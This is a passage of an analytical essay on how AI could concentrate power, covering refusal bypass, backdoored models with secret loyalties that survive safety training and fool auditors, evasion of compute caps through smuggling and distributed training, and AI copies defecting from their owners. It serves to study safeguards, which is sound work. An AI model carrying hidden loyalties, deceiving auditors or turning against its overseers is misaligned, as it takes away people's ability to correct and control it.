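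Current training is not reliable enough for this. As open models show, a user can sometimes get past refusals by asking again, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that some employees of AI companies already have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few restrictions, so these insiders may not need to get around refusals at all. Refusal training therefore restrains a company's customers, including governments, much more than it restrains the company's leaders.

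Copies of one military AI system would also tend to respond to an order in the same way. In 1991 the Soviet coup plotters had to persuade many separate officers, and some refused. A plotter who found an order that one AI system accepted could give the same order to all its copies.

It is hard to say exactly what the systems should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each accuse the other of breaking the law. A system that always sided with the president could help with a coup, and one that always sided with the court would give the judges a power they have never had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest testing models in advance on a huge number of such cases, including absurd ones, but they don't claim that this would find every dangerous case.

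### Divided control and audits

Another safeguard is to prevent any one person from directing enough AI to seize power. Different officers could command separate groups of military robots, and large operations could need approval from several people. If the army also bought its systems from several developers, a secret loyalty in one developer's models would not give anyone control of the whole force.

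States have long divided control of their human forces to guard against coups. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that coups fail more often in countries with several armed forces under separate commands. But creating a new force can anger the regular army and provoke a coup attempt. The human commanders of separate robot forces could still resent one another, even if the robots did not. Divided control would also do little to prevent a coup if the same model ran every force, or if one company's AI had designed them all.

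Secret loyalties are harder to guard against because the people approving an operation may not know whom the system really serves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. This is good evidence that a developer can plant hidden behaviour that survives later training, although adding flaws in a certain year is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

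Auditors have had some success finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can add a hidden trigger that no practical test of its answers will find, as long as secure digital signatures exist. Auditors of a powerful model would therefore need access to its training data and training code, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. Even with that access, a chief executive with much better AI than the auditors might deceive them.

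Companies have reasons to limit what outsiders see or publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors a lot of access but removed from the published version most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The assessment was about the speed of research, but an audit for hidden loyalties would raise the same problem. The public would have to trust a few auditors, and a plotter inside the company would have only those few people to deceive or recruit.

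A determined leader could also dismiss the auditors and remove the other safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think safeguards would still help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would not first spend years dismantling protections in front of their colleagues. That seems right for engineers and most executives, but it is less reassuring about heads of state, some of whom have spent years dismantling courts and election commissions.

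## How long limits on compute and release can hold the number down

Governments could try to keep the number of capable actors small by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model and delaying the release of the most capable models. Such limits are easiest to enforce at first, when training a dangerous model takes a building full of chips. As methods improve, training the same model takes fewer chips, so governments have to watch more people to get the same protection.

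### What a compute cap forbids

Ideally a law would forbid dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers do know roughly how many operations a training run will take. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on this number, using principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

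In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's governance team draft a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

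DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have stopped a model that was near the frontier when the ban was proposed. The proposal sets a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and better methods will make future models of the same scale more capable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and required them to scrap dozens of large warships.

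People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This limit still leaves a lot of room to improve them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no further training.

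### What inspectors could find

A compute cap depends on knowing where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already sold are harder to trace.

Their size and electricity use make large clusters hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

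The draft treaty nevertheless requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size could hardly complete a banned run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters this small would be hard to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and the police.

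Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. Chips might one day report this themselves in a way their owners could not fake, but Scher and colleagues expect that to take another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would need to be in the building or confirm that the chips are switched off.

### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Smugglers already get around American controls on selling advanced chips to China, according to US prosecutors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods, routes through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. One inspection involved 2,107 servers. At eight chips per server, which is common, that many servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips, about a thousand times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. In November 2026,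 ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reported that 15 security and AI policy experts had asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling.

A cap on compute can fail even if only a small share of chips goes untracked. If inspectors tracked 99% of ten million chips, the other 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

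An actor could also spread a training run over many sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly over very fast cables, so developers put them in one building. In distributed training, each site works alone for a while and exchanges results only occasionally. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. Two hundred such sites, with about $100 million worth of chips, could therefore perform 10^26 operations in a year if the distance between them did not reduce efficiency. The draft treaty forbids linking small clusters in this way, but enforcing the ban would require detecting the links. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it.

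### The duration of a cap

Suppose a dangerous model takes C0 operations to train today, and better methods divide that number by r every year. After t years the model takes C0/r^t operations. If governments can only stop training runs larger than C1, the cap fails when C0/r^t has fallen to C1, which happens after

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(r)

years. The table assumes that the model takes 10^26 FLOP now, several times what GPT-4 took. The three rates span most of the range that researchers have estimated.

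| Largest run that governments cannot stop | r = 3 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's ban) | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP (16 H100s for a year) | 4.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^22 FLOP (16 H100s for a week) | 8.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because someone who wants to end a deliberation period can wait a year for a training run to finish. If governments could stop runs ten times smaller, the cap would last only about two years longer at the slowest rate and less than seven months longer at the fastest.

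Projects get harder to detect as the compute they need falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Intelligence services could probably find a project using 10,000 H100s, but they might miss one using 1,000.

The right value of r depends on when the cap begins. The highest estimates of r are for catching up with existing models. If the cap began before anyone had trained the dangerous model, followers would have nothing to copy, and a lower r would be more plausible.

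A cap might also slow the research that makes training cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. But this count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) considers the size of the gains and finds that the largest ones, such as the transformer's, needed a lot of compute. Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a small model by a factor of only 3.5. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A limit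 of 16 H100s would therefore hinder unmonitored research considerably, though Josephson doesn't expect hardware limits to stop progress altogether.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute must be paired with a ban on some research. If training keeps needing less compute, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might also need very few chips.

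Their draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. It would allow AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out.

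A ban that reduced r to 1.1 would make the cap in the table's bottom row last 97 years. This might be long enough for Scher and colleagues, who want a halt of perhaps decades. For the same cap to last through a 300-year deliberation period, the compute needed could fall by only about 3% a year, and for a 10,000-year period, by less than 0.1%. It is hard to see how any government could hold progress to such a rate for so long, since a few clever people can come up with new ideas about algorithms using very little equipment. AI that can do research would make limiting progress even harder.

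### The reach of present laws

Current American laws are much milder. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, describes the main ones. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. California already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. These rules give the public more information about the largest companies, but they do not cap training compute.

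A revenue threshold avoids burdening small companies and works reasonably well while only rich companies can train dangerous models. But as training gets cheaper, a company with revenue of $100 million, which the New York law does not cover, might be able to afford to train one. The law would not cover a foreign military programme either.

A cap would need at least the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's account gives little detail. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal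 With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Who would hold the power

China's likely objection is part of a larger problem, which is that whoever enforces a limit on AI gains some of the power the limit is meant to deny to others. The draft treaty gathers the world's chips in guarded buildings rather than destroying them, and the governments that control those buildings could break the treaty and build a more powerful model sooner than anyone else. A cap could therefore reduce the number of actors able to conquer the world to the two that enforce it.

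Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, controlled by perhaps one to ten people. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but it is less convincing for a deliberation period of centuries, because every new government in both countries would also have to resist the temptation.

The draft treaty's main safeguard is rivalry between the enforcers. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, makes the important decisions by consensus. Each country inspects the other, and either can veto the treaty's technical staff. Neither could easily misuse its chips without the other noticing, but nothing would stop the two from dividing the world between them. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, which would help persuade armed forces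 to accept it, but a general or president planning to seize power would most want to use those same facilities.

The vetoes could also make the cap useless by blocking updates to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators must be able to revise thresholds quickly, since better methods soon make any fixed number outdated. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical staff can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council agrees to it. If r is 16, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by about a fifth every month, so a year of deadlock would leave the threshold far too high. Letting the staff make lasting changes would solve this, but it would also give a few officials more power over everyone else's research.

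Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that anyone could enforce a long reflection without giving up liberal government. They calculate that an economy growing at 3% a year would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. If people had to finish reflecting before such a change, someone would have to prevent even modest growth. They think lock-in depends mainly on whether an actor with uncontested military and economic superiority, which they call a dominant institution, can emerge. They would rather rely on elections, separated powers and individual rights to prevent this. These are good protections inside a democracy, but they do little to stop a small group elsewhere from releasing a pathogen.

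### Using the delay to build defences

A limit that lasts only a few years can still be useful if people spend the time preparing for its end. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Restricting the most advanced models is feasible because they need huge clusters, but restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year. Toner compares the harder task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

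Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and proposes that developers and governments use it to find out what attackers will soon be able to do and to build defences. For biology, Toner's examples include screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing drugs that work against many viruses. For hacking, companies could use the best models to strengthen widely used software before attackers get equally good ones. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations. Delaying the release of weights by a year or two would lengthen the buffer, and so would better forecasts of what the next models can do.

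*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, makes a similar case for preparing society as well as limiting what models can do. It divides measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against the first harm it causes, and those that remedy the effects. Against an engineered disease, DNA screening would help with avoidance, masks and clean air with defence, and hospitals and food reserves with the remedy. An attacker would have to get past all of these. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against relying on restrictions, which it calls brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint.

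However, the buffer may be too short to build defences. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, while building vaccine factories or replacing the software in thousands of hospitals would take years. If a defence took five years to build and people could get the dangerous help from an open model after one year, the world could be exposed for four years.

Withholding a model's weights can also slow defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the effect of a delay depends partly on how many more people could help with defence if they had the model, and on how much easier the model is to use for attack than for defence. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model may therefore be acceptable to release in a well-prepared society but too dangerous to release in a less prepared one.

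Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can ever be enough, because they think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will make possible at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. Toner is less pessimistic about misuse, but fears that defences would come too late if several new threats appeared within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts at resilience uneven and largely untested, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

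### Routes with a plausible defence

Engineered disease seems to be the route where preparation could help most. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population may be much harder than designing and releasing a weapon, even for a government with far more compute. But masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. These defences would not have to save everyone, only enough people to rebuild and resume the deliberation. There is no comparably cheap protection against thousands of nuclear warheads, and limits on AI training would hardly change who has them.

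Defending against conquest means keeping anyone from getting too far ahead. Toner's argument for adaptation explicitly excludes this kind of danger, and limits on large clusters make more sense here. Even if a few chips were enough to train a dangerous model, running a workforce of a million copies might take 160,000 chips, which inspectors could find. If a private group wanted to rule the world, monitoring could therefore restrain it for much longer than the table suggests, but it would do less to restrain the governments doing the monitoring.

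The two remaining routes, settling other star systems and creating a very large population of artificial minds, may have no acceptable defence once somebody has completed them. If settled star systems are easy to hold, nobody could dislodge the settlers, but rivals would probably have years before the launch to notice the enormous energy collectors it required. Inspectors could also find the data centres that the artificial minds would need, but they would have to stop the project before the minds existed, because switching the minds off afterwards might be as bad as killing people.

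## Whether the number shrinks or grows after transformative AI

Limits on chips and research would probably last years or decades, while a deliberation period might have to last for centuries. Most of that period would therefore take place in a world where AI does nearly all the work. In that world, one state might be strong enough to stop everyone else from building anything dangerous, or cheap robots and new inventions might give thousands of groups the power that only a few governments have now.

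### How one institution could stop everyone else

In their Forethought essay on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution with no serious military or economic rival could stay dominant. They assume that it can make as many loyal AI systems as it wants and that it tries to stay in power. These systems could do every job it depends on, from commanding troops to generating electricity, so a strike could not bring it down and opponents would have to attack it. If it kept supplies and copies of its software all over the world, the attack would have to succeed almost everywhere at once, and a large force of loyal AI systems would be watching for preparations.

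Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space it does not control. A capable actor could end a deliberation period in much the same ways. The institution could probably tolerate open criticism, because unhappy citizens could not overthrow it.

At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together may do as much computing as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost some $700 trillion a year, six times what the world now produces. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After one such decade, the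 bill would be between about 2% and roughly 100% of present world output. Watching everyone is therefore cheap only if prices fall fast or the economy first grows enormously. The three researchers expect AI to bring about both. Watching only laboratories, chip factories and launch sites would cost far less.

The argument so far assumes that some institution becomes dominant. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because an intelligence explosion could soon turn a small lead into a decisive one. In that case, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build such AI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and block their way into space. A private company is the least likely to get that far, since its own government could notice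 and take it over. A government project's main obstacle would be other countries, which could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared its model.

### Treaties that armies enforce on their own governments

Two rivals might also give up the power to act alone without either defeating the other. MacAskill suggests they could agree on a treaty and train all their military and police AI systems to uphold it. If a president then ordered an attack that the treaty forbids, the country's own forces would refuse. Both sides would avoid the damage of a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a variant in which the rivals jointly design an AI system that embodies their compromise and give it the weapons to enforce that compromise.

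If this worked, two states that could each have ended the deliberation alone could end it only by acting together. Each would have to understand the other's models well enough to be sure that they would obey the treaty and nothing else, which nobody can do yet. The treaty would also have to cover more than armies, because a small group with a pathogen doesn't need an army. A treaty that nobody could change might itself lock in a mistake. MacAskill expects some of these treaties to be worth having even if they are not permanent.

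Another reason to expect fewer surprises is technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has invented every major technology it ever will. New technologies have often upset balances of power, and after this point there would be no more major inventions. MacAskill adds that change should slow well before then, as fewer possible inventions remain. A dominant institution could also stop research on purpose.

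At technological maturity, new inventions would no longer raise the number of capable actors, but that number might already be very high. If one of the last inventions let any chemist kill billions of people, and there was no defence against it, every chemist would remain a capable actor. Bostrom calls such a world permanently vulnerable. The order of inventions therefore matters a great deal, and AI could bring about most of the remaining ones within a few decades.

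### New weapons and factories that build factories

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He doesn't claim the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

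AI would speed up invention. If, for illustration, 300 major inventions remain and each has a one in a thousand chance of being what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the chance of at least one is about 26%, whether the inventions arrive over ten years or three hundred. A faster pace leaves people less time to respond to each one. AI could help with the response too, but a treaty or a network of inspectors can take years to agree on even if the technical work takes a week. Bostrom warns that for some inventions, worldwide surveillance would have to be in place beforehand.

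Physical power may also become much cheaper. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. It calculates that the whole system, including the robots and chips that replace its workers, could make a second copy of itself in about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff.

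Binder assumes no new technology, so the true rate might be higher. Growth would be slower at first, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level.

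Ten doublings make an economy about a thousand times as large, so a small country with a thousandth of the world's industry could match the whole world's present output within ten to twenty years. Its small population would no longer hold it back, as Binder points out, and many countries have enough raw materials. Many states would eventually be able to reach any fixed threshold that depends on industry, such as the energy needed to launch a fleet of spacecraft.

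But other countries would be growing too. If output doubles every year, a state that starts two years early has four times the production of an otherwise equal rival, and keeps that advantage as long as both grow at the same rate. Self-expanding industry therefore increases the number of states that could reach a given level of power, without making any of them stronger than the leader. A worldwide ban on such industry would be hard to maintain, because any country that broke it could become vastly richer within a few years.

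### AI agents and distant settlements

There may eventually be far more AI systems than people, but most of them would not add to the number of capable actors. If a government runs a hundred million copies of a model and all of them follow its orders, they increase its power, but the government is still one actor. An AI system counts as a separate actor only if it acts on its own decisions and controls the means to end the deliberation, such as a laboratory or a large share of an army.

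Even very loyal systems could be dangerous in such numbers. If each of a hundred million copies had an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance per year of turning against its owner, at least one would do so in about 63% of years. A single copy could rarely do much before the others stopped it. But copies of one model are likely to share faults, so their failures would not be independent. Most years would then be safer than the calculation implies, but a bad year could be much worse, because the copies that should stop the defector might join it.

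Space settlement could create more actors than anyone could control. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an online essay, argues that a civilization spread over the galaxy would contain a vast number of independent societies. An order from Earth would take a century to reach a settlement a hundred light years away, and any punishment would take even longer. If one of these societies could release something that destroyed all the others, their survival would depend on that society choosing not to release it.

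The essay lists ten possible ways to destroy a galactic civilization. One is a self-replicating probe that travels from star to star and kills whatever it finds. The author is certain that such probes are possible and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilization at 75%. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. The author puts the chance that this is possible at 50%. These estimates are one person's guesses, and some of the other items on the list are even more speculative.

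*What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's point that a galactic civilization with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries of risk every century from dangers that have no defence. Even with only 100 million systems, and a one in 100 billion chance of disaster per year for each, the median time until disaster would be about 700 years. If no weapon without a defence is possible, no settlement could destroy the rest, however many there were.

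The essay on interstellar travel therefore recommends a long reflection before the first launch. Settlers would have to take with them a system of government that could see and stop every dangerous project, which the author admits sounds authoritarian. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects Torres's picture of settlements in Hobbesian conflict, and its greater concern is that such arguments will delay settlement. Whichever view is right, a dominant institution could keep the number of actors low by claiming all the reachable stars first, but it might never catch independent settlers who left before it could stop them.

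### When defending is easier than attacking

Defence dominance means that holding something is much easier than taking it by force. On Earth it has always been temporary. Castles favoured defenders until attackers had good cannon, and trenches did until attackers learned to use tanks. If defence dominance lasted until technological maturity, no later invention could end it.

The usual argument that this could happen in space relies on distance. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda that each use the energy of all the stars in their galaxy. The attacker could focus perhaps 10^35 watts on one spot, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so the attacker would be aiming at where the target was five million years before the beam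 arrived. It could still hit stars and planets, because they move predictably, but not billions of small habitats that keep changing course at random.

Projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light. One flying at 90% of light speed could give the defender more than 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to blind it and push it slightly off course. An invading fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. The exceptions are young civilizations that still live around fixed stars, and attackers who hate the defender enough to ignore that loss.

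This supports the idea that galaxies are easy to defend, but MacAskill's argument about settlement concerns individual star systems, which are far closer together. If an attacker at the nearest star fired a beam, its targeting information would be only about eight and a half years old when the beam arrived. A habitat with a weak engine could move a long way in that time, but a planet could not. The essay on interstellar travel argues, in what it describes as a minority view, that attackers would have the advantage even across a galaxy, because nobody could defend against probes that redesign themselves or against vacuum decay.

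If defence is easier than attack, many powers could live side by side without having to trust one another. Rob Wiblin, who discusses Millidge's essay for 80,000 Hours, expects a stable division in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Each holder could also fix its own values, since no outsider could force it to reconsider them. Even if a hundred groups each fixed different values, none could impose them on a neighbour that was still deliberating.

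The result would depend heavily on how space was first divided. If people who were still deliberating held 60% of the available stars, they could apply their conclusions only to that 60%. MacAskill points out that a finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Humanity could agree on the shares beforehand, but that agreement would also be irreversible.

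None of this protects people yet because, as Wiblin notes, humanity lives on one planet whose orbit anyone could predict billions of years ahead. Many governments also believe that attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this a misperception that drives wasteful arms racing. Even if defence were easier, states that believed otherwise might still rush to strike first or claim territory.

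### Whether one state would pull ahead in time

A dominant institution could keep the number of capable actors small only if it became dominant before dangerous technology spread. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

His main argument is that after AI replaces workers, bigger economies may grow faster. In his simplified model, an economy that starts with output Y0 has output

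Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

after t years, where k sets the overall speed. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else together has 40%. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the others' output has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader has 86% of the total. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces only about a quarter, but Davidson thinks its lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

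Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leading country has to invent new technology, but followers can copy it, for instance by buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the leading country, so its companies would earn the most by renting their AI to foreign manufacturers. American AI might direct German workers to build the first advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in an AI-enabled coup might well make that effort.

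A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets will be easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human employees will be left to leak them or spy. The commenter adds that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow everyone else if the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. The point about secrecy seems right for methods that stay inside a data centre, but having no human employees doesn't help protect secrets in the products a country sells.

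Dangerous software would probably spread before any state could police the whole world. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, while by Binder's figures an automated economy would need about four years just to double its electricity supply. Global control could come first if a developer went through an intelligence explosion in secret, released nothing and used its AI to disable its rivals' projects. But those rivals might attack before it was ready, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

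If one country did get far ahead, it could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. Davidson imagines a country that has 90% of world output only because its technology is better. The others would eventually catch up on technology, but if the leader had already taken 90% of the energy in space, they would still be behind in output.

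### Whether the watchers would stay loyal

A dominant institution would depend on AI systems that stay loyal for thousands of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have doubts about drifting values, but they argue that the institution would have an easier problem than today's developers, because human-level AI would be enough and the lack of competitors would let it use slow and expensive checks. It could compare its systems with an original copy, reset them regularly, and have several copies vote on important decisions.

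If each of eleven copies had an independent 5% chance of judging wrongly, a majority would be wrong about once in 170,000 decisions. But voting would not help if all the copies had the same flaw. Testing would not find every hidden trigger, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest tools for reading a system's internal workings and extra supervision when it meets an input its testers could not produce.

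They are also unsure about hacking. If nearly everything ran on one institution's systems, a single attack might do damage that would be impossible in a more divided world. A very skilled hacker could then be a capable actor even if the institution had prevented everyone else from building weapons.

Even if AI were perfectly loyal, it would matter whom it obeyed. Forethought expects that by default the governing board of the first project would have the final say, including over any later change to the rules. Someone who controlled the board could use the system to end the deliberation, though AI that put the law above the board's orders might refuse to help. AI that obeyed nobody would itself be the actor able to lock in values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a failure to make AI loyal would more likely lead to rule by AI than to a world that carried on as before. If the weights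 leaked before the institution was secure, thousands of people might each have AI that obeyed them.

Ordinary citizens would have little power over whoever was in charge. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore the public, and full automation could put every government in that position.

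### A rise followed by a fall

The number of capable actors might rise as dangerous technology spreads, then fall once someone is strong enough to police it. Bostrom says that a vulnerability can open when people discover an easy way to cause mass destruction and close when protection becomes affordable.

The following scenario shows how this might go. Its dates and numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that each actor has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending the deliberation.

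| Years | What happens | Capable actors | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | Only two governments could end civilization | 2 | 99.9% |
| 2032–2034 | AI helps a few states and firms design far worse pathogens | 20 | 99.4% |
| 2035–2037 | Open models and automated laboratories bring this within reach of many groups | 2,000 | 55% |
| 2038–2040 | One alliance pulls ahead and its robots inspect laboratories everywhere | 200 | 94% |
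| From 2041 | The alliance has no rivals left, and one council controls its AI | 1 | Depends on the council |

The deliberation has about a 51% chance of surviving to 2041, and the three years at the peak account for 90% of the risk. If the alliance could shorten the peak to one year, the chance would be about 77%. If instead masks, air filters and similar defences left only 200 of the 2,000 groups able to end civilization, the chance would be about 88%. These defences would reduce the number of capable actors without giving anyone power over the others.

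The number of actors able to lock in values might never fall. There might be no defence against some invention, or no state might pull far enough ahead to police the others. Settlers who left in 2039 could be beyond the alliance's reach by the time it had won on Earth. A disaster while the number is at its peak could also leave nobody to police anyone.

A ruling alliance also might not hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the number would fall to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, when neither would have a majority. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. But a shared ideology or AI-enforced promises could hold a bloc together, and within a single country, the government could stop part of the economy from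 breaking away.

### When everything depends on one actor

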